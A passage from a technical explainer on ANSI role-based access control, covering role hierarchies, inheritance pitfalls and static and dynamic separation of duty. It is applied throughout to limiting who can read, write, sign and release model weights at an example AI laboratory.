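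The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, is more specific. For models that pose systemic risk, it asks developers to authorise only the people and software that need access to the weights, and to review those authorisations at least every six months. It also asks them to limit how many people can reach the weights through an interface without protection against copying, but sets no maximum. A list of roles would help a laboratory with the six-monthly review if its software can show which roles can read the weights.

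### The four teams and the seven permissions

Two changes to the example laboratory would cover most of this work. The job service would let people use the weights without opening them. Trainers and Evaluators would get the query permission, which would raise the number of people who can query the model from one to five. Two people could still open the files. Gus belongs to none of the four teams because deciding on a release is a separate job.

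| Permission | Research | Infrastructure | Evaluation | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Yes | No, automated checks test the servers | Yes | No |
| Write weights | Trainers only, through jobs | No, Trainers start quantization jobs | No, Trainers make test variants | No |
| Read weight files | No, analysis runs on an output-limited server | Two engineers, for faults and transfers | No, a checksum identifies the file | No, tests use a dummy file |
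| Sign the evaluation report | No | No | Yes | No |
| Promote to release | No | No | No | No |
| Grant roles | No | No | No | Access Administrator only |
| Read logs | No | No | No | Auditor only |

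## Role hierarchies and how senior roles accumulate access

Trainers and Evaluators in the example laboratory need to query the model as well as do their own work. Hana can use hierarchical RBAC to declare Trainer and Evaluator senior to Researcher, which gives both roles every permission that Researcher has. She then does not have to grant query access to each person or role separately. ANSI justifies hierarchical RBAC by its efficiency, because many organisations have general permissions that large numbers of people use. Assigning these permissions once to a shared junior role takes fewer entries than assigning them to each senior role, just as roles take fewer entries than access lists.

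Role hierarchies reduce administrative work, but they carry a risk. Each link gives everyone above the junior role every permission that role has now or gains later, which can include permission to read the weight files.

### Seniority as a partial order

Write r1 ≥ r2 when role r1 is senior to role r2 or the two are the same role. The standard requires ≥ to be a partial order, which means that:

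- every role satisfies r ≥ r;
- if r1 ≥ r2 and r2 ≥ r3, then r1 ≥ r3;
- two different roles cannot each be senior to the other.

The order is partial because it need not rank every pair of roles. For example, neither Trainer nor Evaluator is senior to the other. Suppose Hana also creates a Research Lead role above both and moves Jun into it from Researcher. Seniority passes along a chain, so Research Lead is also senior to Researcher.

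A role's authorized users are its assigned users plus everyone who holds a more senior role. In the same way, a role's authorized permissions include those of its juniors:

authorized_users(r) = {u ∈ USERS | r′ ≥ r, (u, r′) ∈ UA}

authorized_permissions(r) = {p ∈ PRMS | r ≥ r′, (p, r′) ∈ PA}

The 2004 text prints r′ ≥ r in both formulas, but Li and colleagues pointed out that the inequality for permissions should be reversed. As printed, the permissions formula would give Researcher the Trainers' permission to write weights and leave Research Lead with no permissions, because it has none of its own. With the corrected formula, Jun can query the model, write weights and sign the evaluation report.

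The standard offers two kinds of hierarchy. A general hierarchy may be any partial order, so a role can have several immediate juniors, as Research Lead does. In a limited hierarchy, a role may have many seniors but only one immediate junior. The 2004 definition of the limited kind is also wrong. It adds this condition:

(r ≥ r1 ∧ r ≥ r2) ⇒ r1 = r2

Li and colleagues observed that this allows only two levels, because whenever r ≥ r1 ≥ r2, the condition forces r1 and r2 to be the same role. Strictly, it allows even less. Every role satisfies r ≥ r, so putting r in place of r1 shows that r cannot have any junior except itself. The correction uses immediate seniority, r ≫ r1, which means that r is senior to r1 and no other role lies between them:

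(r ≫ r1 ∧ r ≫ r2) ⇒ r1 = r2

A product that supports only limited hierarchies could place Trainer and Evaluator above Researcher, but not Research Lead above both, so Hana would have to give Jun the Trainer and Evaluator roles directly. That takes one more entry, and anyone who looked up Jun's assigned roles would see both.

### From two readers to five

Suppose a training run keeps crashing, and Ana and Ben want to attach a debugger to it. Hana runs AddInheritance(Trainer, Cluster Engineer), which makes Trainer senior to Cluster Engineer. The command requires that both roles exist, that Trainer is not already immediately senior to Cluster Engineer, and that the new link would not create a cycle. All three conditions hold, so the command succeeds.

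| Role | Assigned users | Authorized users before the link | Authorized users after the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Lead | Jun | Jun | Jun |
| Trainer | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben, Jun | Ana, Ben, Jun |
| Evaluator | Chen, Dara | Chen, Dara, Jun | Chen, Dara, Jun |
| Researcher | None | Ana, Ben, Chen, Dara, Jun | Ana, Ben, Chen, Dara, Jun |
| Cluster Engineer | Eli, Fay | Eli, Fay | Eli, Fay, Ana, Ben, Jun |

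Five people can now read the weights, up from two, although Hana has not assigned anyone a new role. Jun is one of them, even though he does no debugging, because his role is senior to Trainer. He has four of the laboratory's seven permissions, which would let him train a checkpoint, sign its evaluation report and copy the file out. The laboratory also could not make Trainer and Evaluator mutually exclusive while Research Lead inherits both.

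A limited hierarchy would have blocked the link, because it allows each role only one immediate junior and Trainer already has Researcher. That would have been luck, though, because the rule does not depend on what the roles can do. If Trainer had not been senior to Researcher, the same command would have succeeded.

The number of new readers depends on how many people hold roles above the link. In a laboratory with two Cluster Engineers, 95 Trainers and three managers above the Trainers, the same command would raise the number of readers from two to 100.

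Suppose each reader has an illustrative 1 per cent chance per year of misusing the weights, or of losing a password to someone who does, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of n readers is the source of a theft in a given year is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 2 per cent for two readers, 5 per cent for five and 63 per cent for 100.

The readers' risks are probably not independent, because they share software, managers and working conditions. One malicious package in the training code could compromise every Trainer at once, and a round of redundancies could anger a whole team. If misuse always involved all the readers together, the chance of at least one case would stay at 1 per cent for any number of readers. If no two cases ever coincided, the chances would add up to 5 per cent for five readers and 100 per cent for 100.

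Shared causes do more harm to rules that rely on a second person. If each reader has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in a given year, the chance that two particular readers both go wrong that year is 0.01 per cent if they are independent and 1 per cent if they always go wrong together. Each reader's chance could also rise with the number of readers, since a thief might expect to be harder to identify among 100 people than between two.

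### Three kinds of inheritance

Li and colleagues distinguished three things it could mean for Trainer to be senior to Cluster Engineer. Under user inheritance, everyone authorized for Trainer is also authorized for Cluster Engineer. Under permission inheritance, the Trainer role itself has all the permissions of Cluster Engineer. Under activation inheritance, activating Trainer in a session also activates Cluster Engineer. Ana's access after the roles are linked depends on which kind of inheritance the product uses.

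| If the product has only | Can Ana read the weights when she activates Trainer? | Can Ana activate Cluster Engineer without Trainer? |
|---|---|---|
| User inheritance | No | Yes |
| Permission inheritance | Yes | No |
| Activation inheritance | Yes | No |

The middle column shows whether a malicious package in Ana's training job can read the weights during an ordinary working session. With user inheritance alone, the package would have to activate the Cluster Engineer role before it could read them.

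The ANSI standard's reference model defines a role hierarchy in terms of both users and permissions, but an annex lets vendors decide whether activating a senior role also activates its junior roles. Li and colleagues inferred from the way AddActiveRole works that the functional specification uses user and permission inheritance without activation inheritance. That combination lets people get around limits on which roles may be active together.

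The standard is inconsistent about whether activating a senior role is enough to use permissions inherited from a junior one. Its chapter on hierarchies redefines CreateSession and AddActiveRole but leaves CheckAccess as it was in core RBAC, where it counts only permissions that belong directly to an active role. A product that followed that chapter exactly would refuse Ana's read until she activated Cluster Engineer, which is user inheritance alone, while one that followed the reference model would let her read at once. A laboratory can test its product by activating only the senior role and trying to open a dummy file.

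Li and colleagues recommended using user and permission inheritance at all times, and adding activation inheritance where several roles can be active together. Part of their reason was convenience, because with user inheritance alone, people must know which junior roles exist and activate them. This inconvenience is useful for a role that can read the weights, because people then read them only when they mean to.

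In *RBAC Standard Rationale*, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu objected that interpreting hierarchies differently in different circumstances would confuse practitioners. They also called much of Li and colleagues' analysis moot because the standard lets people activate a junior role without its senior. But Li and colleagues had said only that activation inheritance alone doesn't allow this, and user inheritance allows it in the standard. This second objection therefore doesn't settle what a given product does when Ana activates Trainer.

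ANSI's formal definition of DeassignUser removes people only from roles they were assigned directly, but the annex lets vendors extend this to inherited roles. Suppose Hana wants Jun to stop being a Cluster Engineer, a role Jun has only through inheritance. If the vendor hasn't added the extension, Hana has to take the Research Lead role away from Jun or delete the inheritance link, which would also stop Ana and Ben from being Cluster Engineers.

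### What temporary links leave behind

Hana should delete the debugging link once the run is stable, but the hierarchy might not return to its earlier state, as Li and colleagues showed with an example from a software company.

In their example, Project Manager is senior to both Engineer and Quality Assurance. Shortly before a release, the company wants engineers to help with quality assurance, so an administrator makes Engineer senior to Quality Assurance as a temporary measure. After the release, the administrator deletes the link. The standard's formal definition of DeleteInheritance now removes more than the administrator intended:

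1. The standard keeps only the resulting order, and treats as links only the pairs with no role between them.
2. With Engineer above Quality Assurance, Engineer lies between Project Manager and Quality Assurance. The direct link from Project Manager to Quality Assurance therefore drops out, leaving a chain of two links.
3. Deleting the link from Engineer to Quality Assurance breaks the chain, and Project Manager loses access to Quality Assurance, which it had before the release.

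The annex permits another version of the command, which preserves the relationships that a deleted link implied. Project Manager then keeps its access, but another role ends up with too much. Suppose Architect is senior only to Engineer. While the temporary link exists, architects inherit Quality Assurance's permissions through Engineer. They keep those permissions after the link is deleted, although they had them only because engineers did.

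The version that preserves access is dangerous for the laboratory. If Hana uses it to delete the link from Trainer to Cluster Engineer, Ana and Ben can no longer read the weights, but Jun still can, because Research Lead remains senior to Cluster Engineer. The number of readers falls from five to three, whereas the formal version would bring it back to two. Mistakes made with the formal version are also easier to discover, since a project manager who loses access will complain within a day, while people seldom report access they do not need. A laboratory should therefore ask for the formal version, at least for roles that can read checkpoints.

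Li and colleagues proposed a fix that works in both of their examples. The system would store only the links that someone added and compute the order from them. Deleting the temporary link would then leave Project Manager's two original links and Architect's one in place. For speed, a product could also store the computed order, as long as it records which relationships someone added and which were computed.

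Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu replied that the standard describes the hierarchy mathematically and does not address how a product represents it internally. They doubted that changing the hierarchy was the right way to arrange temporary access and suggested delegation instead. They added that vendors could define further operations for deleting links. They also wrote that implied links remain after a deletion under the standard, but the standard's formal definition removes them and its annex allows either.

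Their advice on temporary access suits the debugging case. If Hana had given Ana the Cluster Engineer role for a day, only one person would have gained access, and removing the role would have left nothing behind. But the advice does not help with permanent reorganisations, where an administrator has good reasons to add and delete links and can run into the same errors.

### Which links to allow

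A laboratory can avoid most of these problems by being selective about the links it creates. *The Uses of Role Hierarchies in Access Control* (Moffett and Lupu, 1999) distinguishes three relationships that people tend to merge into one hierarchy. In a generalisation hierarchy, the senior role is a specialised form of the junior one, as a cardiologist is a kind of doctor. An activity hierarchy ranks roles by the work they are responsible for, so financial control includes accounting. A supervision hierarchy follows the organisation chart.

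Trainer above Researcher is a generalisation, since everyone who trains models does research on them. Research Lead above Trainer is supervision. Trainer above Cluster Engineer fits none of the three relationships, because a Trainer is not a kind of Cluster Engineer, does not supervise any and is not responsible for the cluster. Asking Hana which relationship the new link expressed would have exposed the problem before she added it.

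Early RBAC work encouraged organisations to base role hierarchies on the organisation chart. Sandhu and colleagues described hierarchies as a natural way to reflect lines of authority and responsibility, and the ANSI standard repeats the idea. Moffett (1998) warned that inheriting access through a hierarchy can conflict with the ways organisations control their staff: separation of duties, delegation, and supervision and review. Moffett and Lupu explained that a manager who delegates work gives up the power to do it directly, but keeps the right to take it back and reviews it afterwards. If Jun can write weights himself, he may end up reviewing his own training run.

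Moffett and Lupu allowed some exceptions. They thought managers could reasonably read their staff's finished documents, because the control principles they had in mind protect records from unauthorised changes, not from readers. This exception should not extend to checkpoints, because read access is enough to steal them. They also thought inheritance might suit expert-led organisations with very active bosses, which describes many research teams. But if Jun trains models himself, Hana can give him the Trainer role for that work, and he would not automatically gain whatever she later places below Evaluator.

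Taking Research Lead out of the hierarchy and returning Jun to Researcher would reduce the number of readers from five to four. However, Hana would have to approve each further permission he needs, and he could not stand in when Ana and Ben are both away. For absences, Moffett and Lupu suggested limiting inheritance to one level and later reviewing what the manager did. That rule would give Jun the Trainers' permissions but not those of Cluster Engineer. The standard does not support it, because in a partial order a senior role inherits from every role below it in the chain.

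### Private roles and permissions that do not pass upwards

Ana and Ben still have access through the debugging link after Jun is removed. Private roles, which come from the 1996 family of models, can protect the weights while keeping the link. A private role holds the permissions that nobody else should inherit, and no role is senior to it. In Moffett and Lupu's example, nurses hold the role Nurse′, which is senior to Nurse. Nurse has no members and only passes shared permissions to other roles.

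Suppose the Trainers' debugging mostly requires crash reports. Hana can leave permission to read those reports in Cluster Engineer, create a more senior role called Cluster Engineer′, and move (read, weight files) and both Eli and Fay into it. Trainer remains senior to Cluster Engineer, so Ana and Ben can read the reports, and so can Jun if Research Lead stays in the hierarchy, but only Eli and Fay can read the weights.

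The laboratory now has an extra role to maintain. Moffett and Lupu pointed out that if everyone has private files or drafts to protect from their superiors, everyone needs a private role, and the extra roles cancel much of the hierarchy's benefit. A laboratory can limit the number of extra roles by creating private ones only for permissions that could expose or alter a checkpoint. It also has to keep those roles private. AddInheritance's conditions do not stop an administrator from later placing another role above Cluster Engineer′, so the laboratory needs its own rule against this or an extra product feature that prevents it.

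Crampton (2003), in *On Permissions, Inheritance and Role Hierarchies*, put the restriction on the permission instead of the role. An "up" permission passes to more senior roles, a "down" permission to more junior ones, and a "neutral" permission stays with the roles that hold it directly. If the laboratory marked (read, weight files) as neutral, no role Hana placed above Cluster Engineer would inherit it, and the laboratory would not need Cluster Engineer′.

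The neutral mark alone would not be enough, however, because people can still activate any role below their own. Ana could activate Cluster Engineer and use the neutral permission there. Crampton acknowledged this gap and suggested giving each user a floor, which is a set of roles that the user cannot activate, nor can they activate any role below those. Ana, Ben and Jun would each need a floor at Cluster Engineer. The 2004 standard has neither neutral permissions nor floors, and Crampton left floors for further research.

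### Activating less and reviewing more

Hierarchies also let people work with less access than they have. Sandhu (1998), in *Role Activation Hierarchies*, noted that someone in a senior role can activate only a junior one. If Jun starts his day with only Researcher active, his session can query the model but cannot write weights, sign reports or read files. As when Ben covers for Fay, this limits what malicious code can reach, but it does not reduce the number of people who can read the files, because Jun can switch to Research Lead whenever he likes.

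Sandhu proposed two hierarchies, one for inheriting permissions and another for activating roles. The activation hierarchy includes the inheritance hierarchy and can extend beyond it. In his example, a shop manager may also serve as a cashier but must not use both roles at once, so Manager is senior to Cashier for activation but does not inherit its permissions. The laboratory could treat Trainer and Cluster Engineer the same way. Ana's ordinary training sessions would not be able to read the weights, and she would have to activate Cluster Engineer deliberately to debug a run. Five people could still activate Cluster Engineer if Research Lead stayed above Trainer. The arrangement therefore suits a laboratory that accepts all five as readers but wants them to use the access rarely.

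Whatever arrangement the laboratory chooses, it should regularly check who can read the weights. In a product with role hierarchies, AuthorizedUsers is an ordinary review function, not an optional one. For Cluster Engineer, it returns five names, while AssignedUsers returns two. The other three people, Ana, Ben and Jun, gained access through seniority. A script can make the same comparison for every role that can read checkpoints.

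ANSI describes the optional function RoleOperationsOnObject as including inherited operations, but the printed formula tests only the role's own permissions. A product that followed the formula would list Trainer's permission to write the weight files but omit its inherited permission to read them. The formula for UserOperationsOnObject, which is also optional, includes inherited permissions, so checking person by person is safer.

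The six-monthly review in the European Union's Code of Practice would be too slow, since the debugging link could stay in place for half a year. It would be better to compare the two lists before each change to the hierarchy takes effect, when an administrator can still see that a command meant for two Trainers would also give Jun access.

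## Static separation of duty: limits on which roles one person may hold

As Research Lead, Jun can write the model's weights and sign the evaluation report on them. Hana can forbid this combination with static separation of duty (SSD), an optional component of the standard. An SSD constraint limits how many roles from a given set one person may hold. The limit applies whether or not the person is logged in.

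### The constraint and when the system checks it

ANSI defines an SSD constraint as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is a number from 2 up to the size of the set. Nobody may hold n or more of the roles:

∀(rs, n) ∈ SSD, ∀t ⊆ rs: |t| ≥ n ⇒ ⋂ assigned_users(r) = ∅, for all r ∈ t

The formula takes every group t of at least n roles from the set and requires that no person holds all the roles in the group. In their critique of the standard, Li and colleagues gave a shorter version, in which assigned_roles(u) is the set of roles assigned to person u:

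∀(rs, n) ∈ SSD, ∀u ∈ USERS: |assigned_roles(u) ∩ rs| < n

Earlier models could only forbid pairs of roles, which ANSI considered too restrictive. It gives the example of a purchasing function with four roles, of which nobody may hold three. Rules about pairs cannot express this without also forbidding a pair that the company allows.

To separate the steps of a release, Hana wants the constraint ({Trainer, Evaluator, Releaser}, 2), under which nobody may hold more than one of the three roles. In a system with a role hierarchy, the standard replaces assigned_users with authorized_users in the formula, so inherited roles count too. Jun's only assigned role is Research Lead, which is not in the set, so he would satisfy the constraint under assigned_users. But he inherits Trainer and Evaluator, so he violates it under authorized_users.

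The system checks the constraint when Hana creates it, adds a role to its set, changes n, assigns a person to a role or adds an inheritance link. CreateSsdSet, the command that creates a constraint, fails if anyone already violates it, so Hana has to take the Research Lead role away from Jun before creating the constraint.

The order of these steps should not matter, but it does if a product follows the printed formulas. Suppose Research Lead has no members when Hana creates the constraint, and she assigns Jun to it a week later. Under ANSI's text, AssignUser is valid only if the constraints still hold afterwards, so the command should fail. But the printed formula adds Jun only to Research Lead, not to its junior roles. Since Research Lead is not in the constraint's role set, the formula finds no conflict. A laboratory can test its product for this by assigning a dummy account to a vacant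 senior role.

Li and colleagues pointed out a related gap in products where roles inherit permissions but not users. In those products, members of Research Lead would not count as Trainers or Evaluators, so Jun could hold that role without violating the constraint.

### The fewest people a constraint guarantees

Suppose a task needs m roles, each with a necessary permission found in no other role. Somebody has to hold each of the m roles. If a constraint (rs, n) covers them all, each person can hold at most n − 1, so a group of p people can hold at most p × (n − 1) between them. To cover all m roles, the group needs at least this many people, where the brackets mean rounding up:

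fewest people = ⌈m / (n − 1)⌉

With n = 2, each person can hold only one of the Trainer, Evaluator and Releaser roles, so filling all three takes at least three people. With n = 3, each person can hold two of the roles, so two people are enough. ANSI's purchasing function also needs only two people, although it has four roles.

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, worked in the opposite direction, starting from the minimum number of people, k, that an organisation wants to involve and asking how many roles the constraint must cover. The smallest such number of roles is (k − 1)(n − 1) + 1. With one role fewer, k − 1 people could cover the whole set by taking n − 1 roles each.

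Suppose a larger laboratory divides a release among five roles and wants to involve at least three people. It can put all five roles in one set with n = 3, so that nobody holds more than two. Or it can put any three of the five in a set with n = 2, which leaves the other two roles unrestricted. There are ten ways to choose the three, so the laboratory has eleven single constraints to choose from.

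Each of the eleven also forbids a harmless assignment. For example, the limit of two roles per person forbids one person from holding three of the five roles while two others hold one each, even though a release would still take three people. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri proved that constraints can match the goal exactly only when k is two or equals the number of roles. With a three-role release, the example laboratory can therefore require either two or three people without blocking any harmless assignment.

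### The goal and the mechanism

The formula for the minimum number of people holds only if each role has a necessary permission that no other role has, and the SSD component does not check this. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri therefore separated the goal, a separation-of-duty policy, from the mechanism, a role-exclusion constraint. The two are easy to confuse because the standard calls the mechanism "static separation of duty".

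A policy consists of a set of permissions P and a number of people k, where 1 < k ≤ |P|. It is met if no k − 1 people together have all the permissions in P. A policy is defined without roles, so it can also apply to a system that has none. A constraint is defined only in terms of roles, so whether it achieves the policy depends on which permissions those roles have.

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri illustrated separation-of-duty policies with a four-step purchase: ordering goods, checking the invoice, checking the delivery and authorising payment. One policy requires at least three people to complete the four steps, and another requires different people to order and to pay. In their example company, Alice works in the warehouse and in finance, Bob in accounting and in quality control, and Carl in engineering. The company breaks the first policy because Alice and Bob can complete a purchase without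 Carl. Alice can check deliveries and authorise payment, and Bob can check invoices and, through quality control, place orders.

The laboratory also needs two policies. The first covers the whole release:

({(write, weight files), (sign, evaluation report), (promote, weight files)}, 3)

The second policy, ({(write, weight files), (sign, evaluation report)}, 2), stops anyone from both training a model and signing the report on it. The first policy already implies this, because a person with both permissions would need only one other person to complete a release. Stating it separately is still useful because a laboratory that can spare only two people for releases may have to relax the first policy but should keep the second.

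Li, Tripunitara and Bizri warned that an organisation that treats its constraints as the goal may never record what they were meant to achieve, and so cannot tell when a change in permissions has made the constraints inadequate. Even a policy that is never violated limits only the permissions a person holds at any one time. If Ana moved from Trainer to Evaluator, she could sign the report on a checkpoint she had trained, unless the system also checked who did the earlier steps.

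### Kuhn's results on exclusive roles

Richard Kuhn had already studied the case of k = 2, in which no single person may have every permission for a task. In *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* (1997), he proved several results about mutually exclusive roles, which nobody may hold together.

Two mutually exclusive roles cannot have a common senior role. Suppose nobody may hold both Trainer and Evaluator, and Research Lead is senior to both. Anyone who holds a senior role is also a member of the roles below it, so a Research Lead would be authorized for both Trainer and Evaluator, which violates the constraint. For the same reason, neither of two mutually exclusive roles can be senior to the other.

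A system with even one exclusive pair therefore cannot have an all-powerful "root" role, because a role senior to every other role would be senior to both members of the pair. This limit applies only to roles, and a storage server's operating system normally has its own root account, which can open any file regardless of role constraints. The laboratory has to control that account separately.

Mutually exclusive roles may inherit from the same junior role. Kuhn gives the example of a hospital where every role inherits basic permissions from an "employee" role. Trainer and Evaluator can therefore both continue to inherit from Researcher.

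*Constraint Generation for Separation of Duty* (Chen and Li, 2006) treats the conflict slightly differently. It allows a common senior to exist in the hierarchy, but nobody can ever hold that role, so there is no reason to keep it. The paper also extends the result to larger n. A role is unusable if it is senior to n or more of the roles in a constraint's set, counting the role itself if it is in the set. An administrator can find such roles quickly by counting how many members of the set lie at or below each role.

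With n = 3, the Research Lead role could stay, because it is senior to only two of the three release roles. But Jun could then train a model and sign its evaluation report, which the laboratory's second policy forbids. The laboratory must therefore remove the Research Lead role and return Jun to the Researcher role.

Making two roles mutually exclusive does not guarantee that their permissions stay separate. Kuhn described two such roles, P and Q, where Q has permissions b and c. If role R also has b and role S also has c, a person who holds P, R and S has all the permissions of both P and Q.

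Kuhn showed that complete exclusion closes this gap. Under complete exclusion, a permission that belongs to an exclusive role belongs to no other role. To train a model and sign its report alone, a person would need permission to write weights, which only Trainer has, and permission to sign, which only Evaluator has. They would therefore have to hold both roles, which the constraint forbids.

The argument depends only on the permissions that the task needs, so the laboratory can let several roles query the model as long as write, sign and promote each belong to one role. Kuhn also considered a weaker rule, partial exclusion, which requires only that each of two exclusive roles have a permission the other lacks. He proved that this rule is necessary for safety but not sufficient, because P and Q can satisfy it while R and S still grant Q's permissions.

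### How Ana gets both permissions

Suppose Hana has moved Jun and created the constraint ({Trainer, Evaluator, Releaser}, 2). A few months later, the laboratory sets up an On-call role for people who handle urgent faults. A broken release might need replacing on a Sunday night, when Chen and Dara are asleep, and the replacement needs a signed evaluation report. Hana therefore gives the On-call role permission to sign these reports and puts Ana on the rota.

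| Step | Command | What the system checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana gives On-call the sign permission | GrantPermission | The permission and the role exist | Accepted |
| Hana assigns Ana to On-call | AssignUser | Ana would hold fewer than two of Trainer, Evaluator and Releaser | Accepted, since she holds only Trainer |

Ana can now write weights and sign the evaluation report, although she has never violated the constraint. The SSD component adds a check to AssignUser but leaves GrantPermission as it was in core RBAC, so the system accepts the new permission without checking any constraint. The minimum number of people needed to complete a release has fallen from three to two, Ana and Gus. The formula no longer applies because Evaluator no longer has a permission that no other role has.

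The simplest repair is to take the sign permission away from On-call and put Chen and Dara on a separate rota for urgent reports, which restores complete exclusion. If On-call must be able to sign, the laboratory needs another constraint. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri's method is to list every minimal set of roles that together have all the permissions for the task. Here, the sets are {Trainer, Evaluator, Releaser} and {Trainer, On-call, Releaser}. A constraint with n = 2 on each set brings the minimum number of people back to three. Chen can still be on call, because Evaluator and On-call do not appear in the same set. Hana cannot create the second constraint until she removes Ana from one of Ana's two roles.

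If Hana gave the sign permission to Releaser, Trainer and Releaser would together have all three permissions, and two people with one role each could complete a release. No constraint could prevent this. Chen and Li proved that no set of constraints can enforce a policy requiring k people if k − 1 roles together have every permission the policy lists. An administrator should look for such combinations before writing any constraints.

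### How hard it is to find such gaps

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri studied how much computation it takes to check policies and constraints.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Do people's present roles meet the policy? | coNP-complete |
| Do people's present roles satisfy the constraints? | Efficient |
| Do the constraints guarantee the policy, whatever roles people receive later? | coNP-complete |

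In a coNP-complete question, a violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can always rule out violations quickly. For the first question, a violation is a group of k − 1 people who together have all the permissions, and the obvious method is to try every group of that size. The second question is easy because each constraint applies to one person at a time. The system counts how many roles in the set each person holds, and after a new assignment it needs to recount only for that person.

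The third result surprised Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, who wrote that it cast doubt on a method researchers had used for years without question. It holds even in the simplest case, where each constraint forbids just one pair of roles and the policy requires only two people. The difficulty comes from the number of ways roles can share permissions, as On-call and Evaluator did.

These results describe the worst case as systems grow, and a laboratory's release policy is much simpler. Checking a policy that requires at least two people means checking each person's permissions once. If the policy requires at least three, a laboratory with 2,000 staff could check all 1,999,000 pairs of people by computer in seconds. It could also group staff by which of the three release permissions they have. Leaving out people with none, there are at most seven groups, and so at most 21 pairs of groups to compare.

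This direct check would have exposed Ana's access as soon as she went on call. It needs the optional review function UserPermissions, however.

Checking the constraints themselves could have exposed the problem earlier, when Hana gave On-call the sign permission. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri showed how to turn this check into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a list of logical statements all true. Let T, E, R and O mean that one person holds Trainer, Evaluator, Releaser and On-call respectively. To break the second policy without breaking the constraint, that person's roles must satisfy these conditions:

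- T, because only Trainers can write weights;
- E or O, because Evaluators and people on call can sign;
- not both T and E, not both T and R, and not both E and R, because of the constraint.

A satisfiability solver would return T and O as true and E and R as false, which matches the roles Ana holds exactly. Before Hana's change, the second condition was E alone, which contradicts T and the constraint, so there was no solution and the policy was safe. Each inheritance link adds a condition that anyone with the senior role also has the junior one. For larger k, the problem contains a copy of these variables for each of k − 1 people.

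The size of this problem depends on the number of roles, not the number of staff. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri cited a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles, and an estimate that roles usually number 3 to 4 per cent of users. At that rate, a laboratory of 2,000 people would have 60 to 80 roles. Checking every combination of 80 roles one by one would be infeasible, but solvers rule out large blocks of combinations at once and can easily handle a problem with 80 variables.

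There is less direct evidence. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri did not test their method on a real organisation's roles. Chen and Li built a tool around MiniSAT, an open-source solver, but published only two small examples, the larger with seven roles, and no timings. With one of the tool's two algorithms, an administrator starts with the existing constraints. Whenever the solver finds a way around them, the tool proposes new constraints that would block it, and the administrator chooses one. In the on-call case, the tool could propose making Trainer and On-call exclusive.

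Li, Tripunitara and Bizri noted that the constraints need checking again only when someone adds an inheritance link or gives a role one of the permissions in a policy. A laboratory could run the solver before accepting either change, and run the direct check every night in case someone has bypassed the solver.

### Why separation of duty does little against copying

A policy must have 1 < k ≤ |P|, so it cannot cover a task that needs only one permission. Eli needs only (read, weight files) to copy the weights, so he could still do it alone if he were removed from every other role. Destroying a checkpoint also takes only one permission, and Ana can do it alone by overwriting the file.

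If a tampered model can reach customers only when a Trainer, an Evaluator and the Releaser all go wrong in the same year, the earlier illustrative figure of an independent 1 per cent risk per person per year gives a chance of 0.0199 × 0.0199 × 0.01, or about 0.0004 per cent. That is about 5,000 times lower than the 2 per cent chance of a theft through one of the two readers.

The figure for releases is optimistic, because a shared cause could raise it to as much as 1 per cent. Separation of duty guarantees that a second person takes part, but Chen could still miss a hidden behaviour and sign in good faith, in which case Ana would not need Chen's knowing cooperation.

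Role exclusion can at least limit how many people can read the weights. If Hana had made Trainer and Cluster Engineer exclusive, the system would have refused the debugging link that gave Ana, Ben and Jun access. But any remaining reader could still steal the weights alone.

To require two people, the laboratory has to split reading the files into two steps. Cluster Engineer would have permission to request a reading but no longer to read the files directly. A new Read Approver role, which could go to Gus, would have permission to approve requests. The storage service would open the files to Eli only after it had received both a request and an approval. Because the task would then need two permissions, the laboratory could set a policy with k = 2 and enforce it by making Cluster Engineer and Read Approver mutually exclusive. Anthropic's two-party control works on the same principle.

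The arrangement protects the files only if no person or role, such as a forgotten Backup Operator role, keeps the old read permission. As with the job service, the laboratory must also control the storage service's account and changes to its code.

Making the two roles exclusive also prevents Eli and Fay from approving each other's requests. A laboratory that wanted to allow this would have to check each approval against the record of who made the request. Because Gus is the only approver, all reading stops when he is away.

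Even when every step works, Gus approves only the reason Eli gives for opening the files. Once they are open, Eli can copy them unless another control limits how much data leaves the system. A thief in Eli's position could therefore cite a plausible fault to repair and steal the files without Gus's collusion.

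## Dynamic and history-based separation of duty

Under the static constraint, Ana cannot sign any evaluation report while she is a Trainer, even on a model she has never worked on. That is inconvenient when Dara is on leave and Chen needs help. Dynamic separation of duty (DSD), the standard's remaining optional component, lets Ana hold both roles but not have both active at the same time. It does not stop her from signing the report on her own checkpoint. To prevent that, the laboratory has to go beyond the 2004 standard by recording who produced each checkpoint and checking every signature against the record.

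### A limit on active roles

A DSD constraint is a pair (rs, n), like a static one, but it counts the roles active in a session instead of the roles a person holds. Li and colleagues gave a short equivalent of the standard's formula:

∀(rs, n) ∈ DSD, ∀s ∈ SESSIONS: |session_roles(s) ∩ rs| < n

Suppose Hana replaces the static constraint with the dynamic constraint ({Trainer, Evaluator, Releaser}, 2) and gives Ana the Evaluator role as well. AssignUser succeeds because DSD adds no check to that command. The system checks the constraint when someone opens a session or activates another role. If Ana tries to activate Evaluator while Trainer is active, AddActiveRole fails, and she has to drop Trainer first.

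ANSI illustrates DSD with a person who is authorized as both Cashier and Cashier Supervisor. A supervisor acknowledges corrections to a cashier's open cash drawer. To act as supervisor, this person must first drop the Cashier role, which forces the drawer to close. ANSI concludes that no conflict of interest arises as long as nobody can act in both roles at the same time.

The example works because a person's drawer is closed by the time they leave the Cashier role, so they cannot approve corrections to their own open drawer. A checkpoint, however, stays on disk after the session that produced it ends.

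### One session or all of them

The ANSI standard's text describes DSD as a limit on the roles a person can activate "within or across" their sessions. But its formula tests each session separately, and so do the commands in the functional specification, where CreateDsdSet forbids combinations of roles in the same session. A product that follows the formula would let Ana keep Trainer active in one window and Evaluator in another. ANSI's store describes the current edition too briefly to show which rule it uses. A buyer should check the DSD clause in the edition the contract names, and test the product by opening two sessions.

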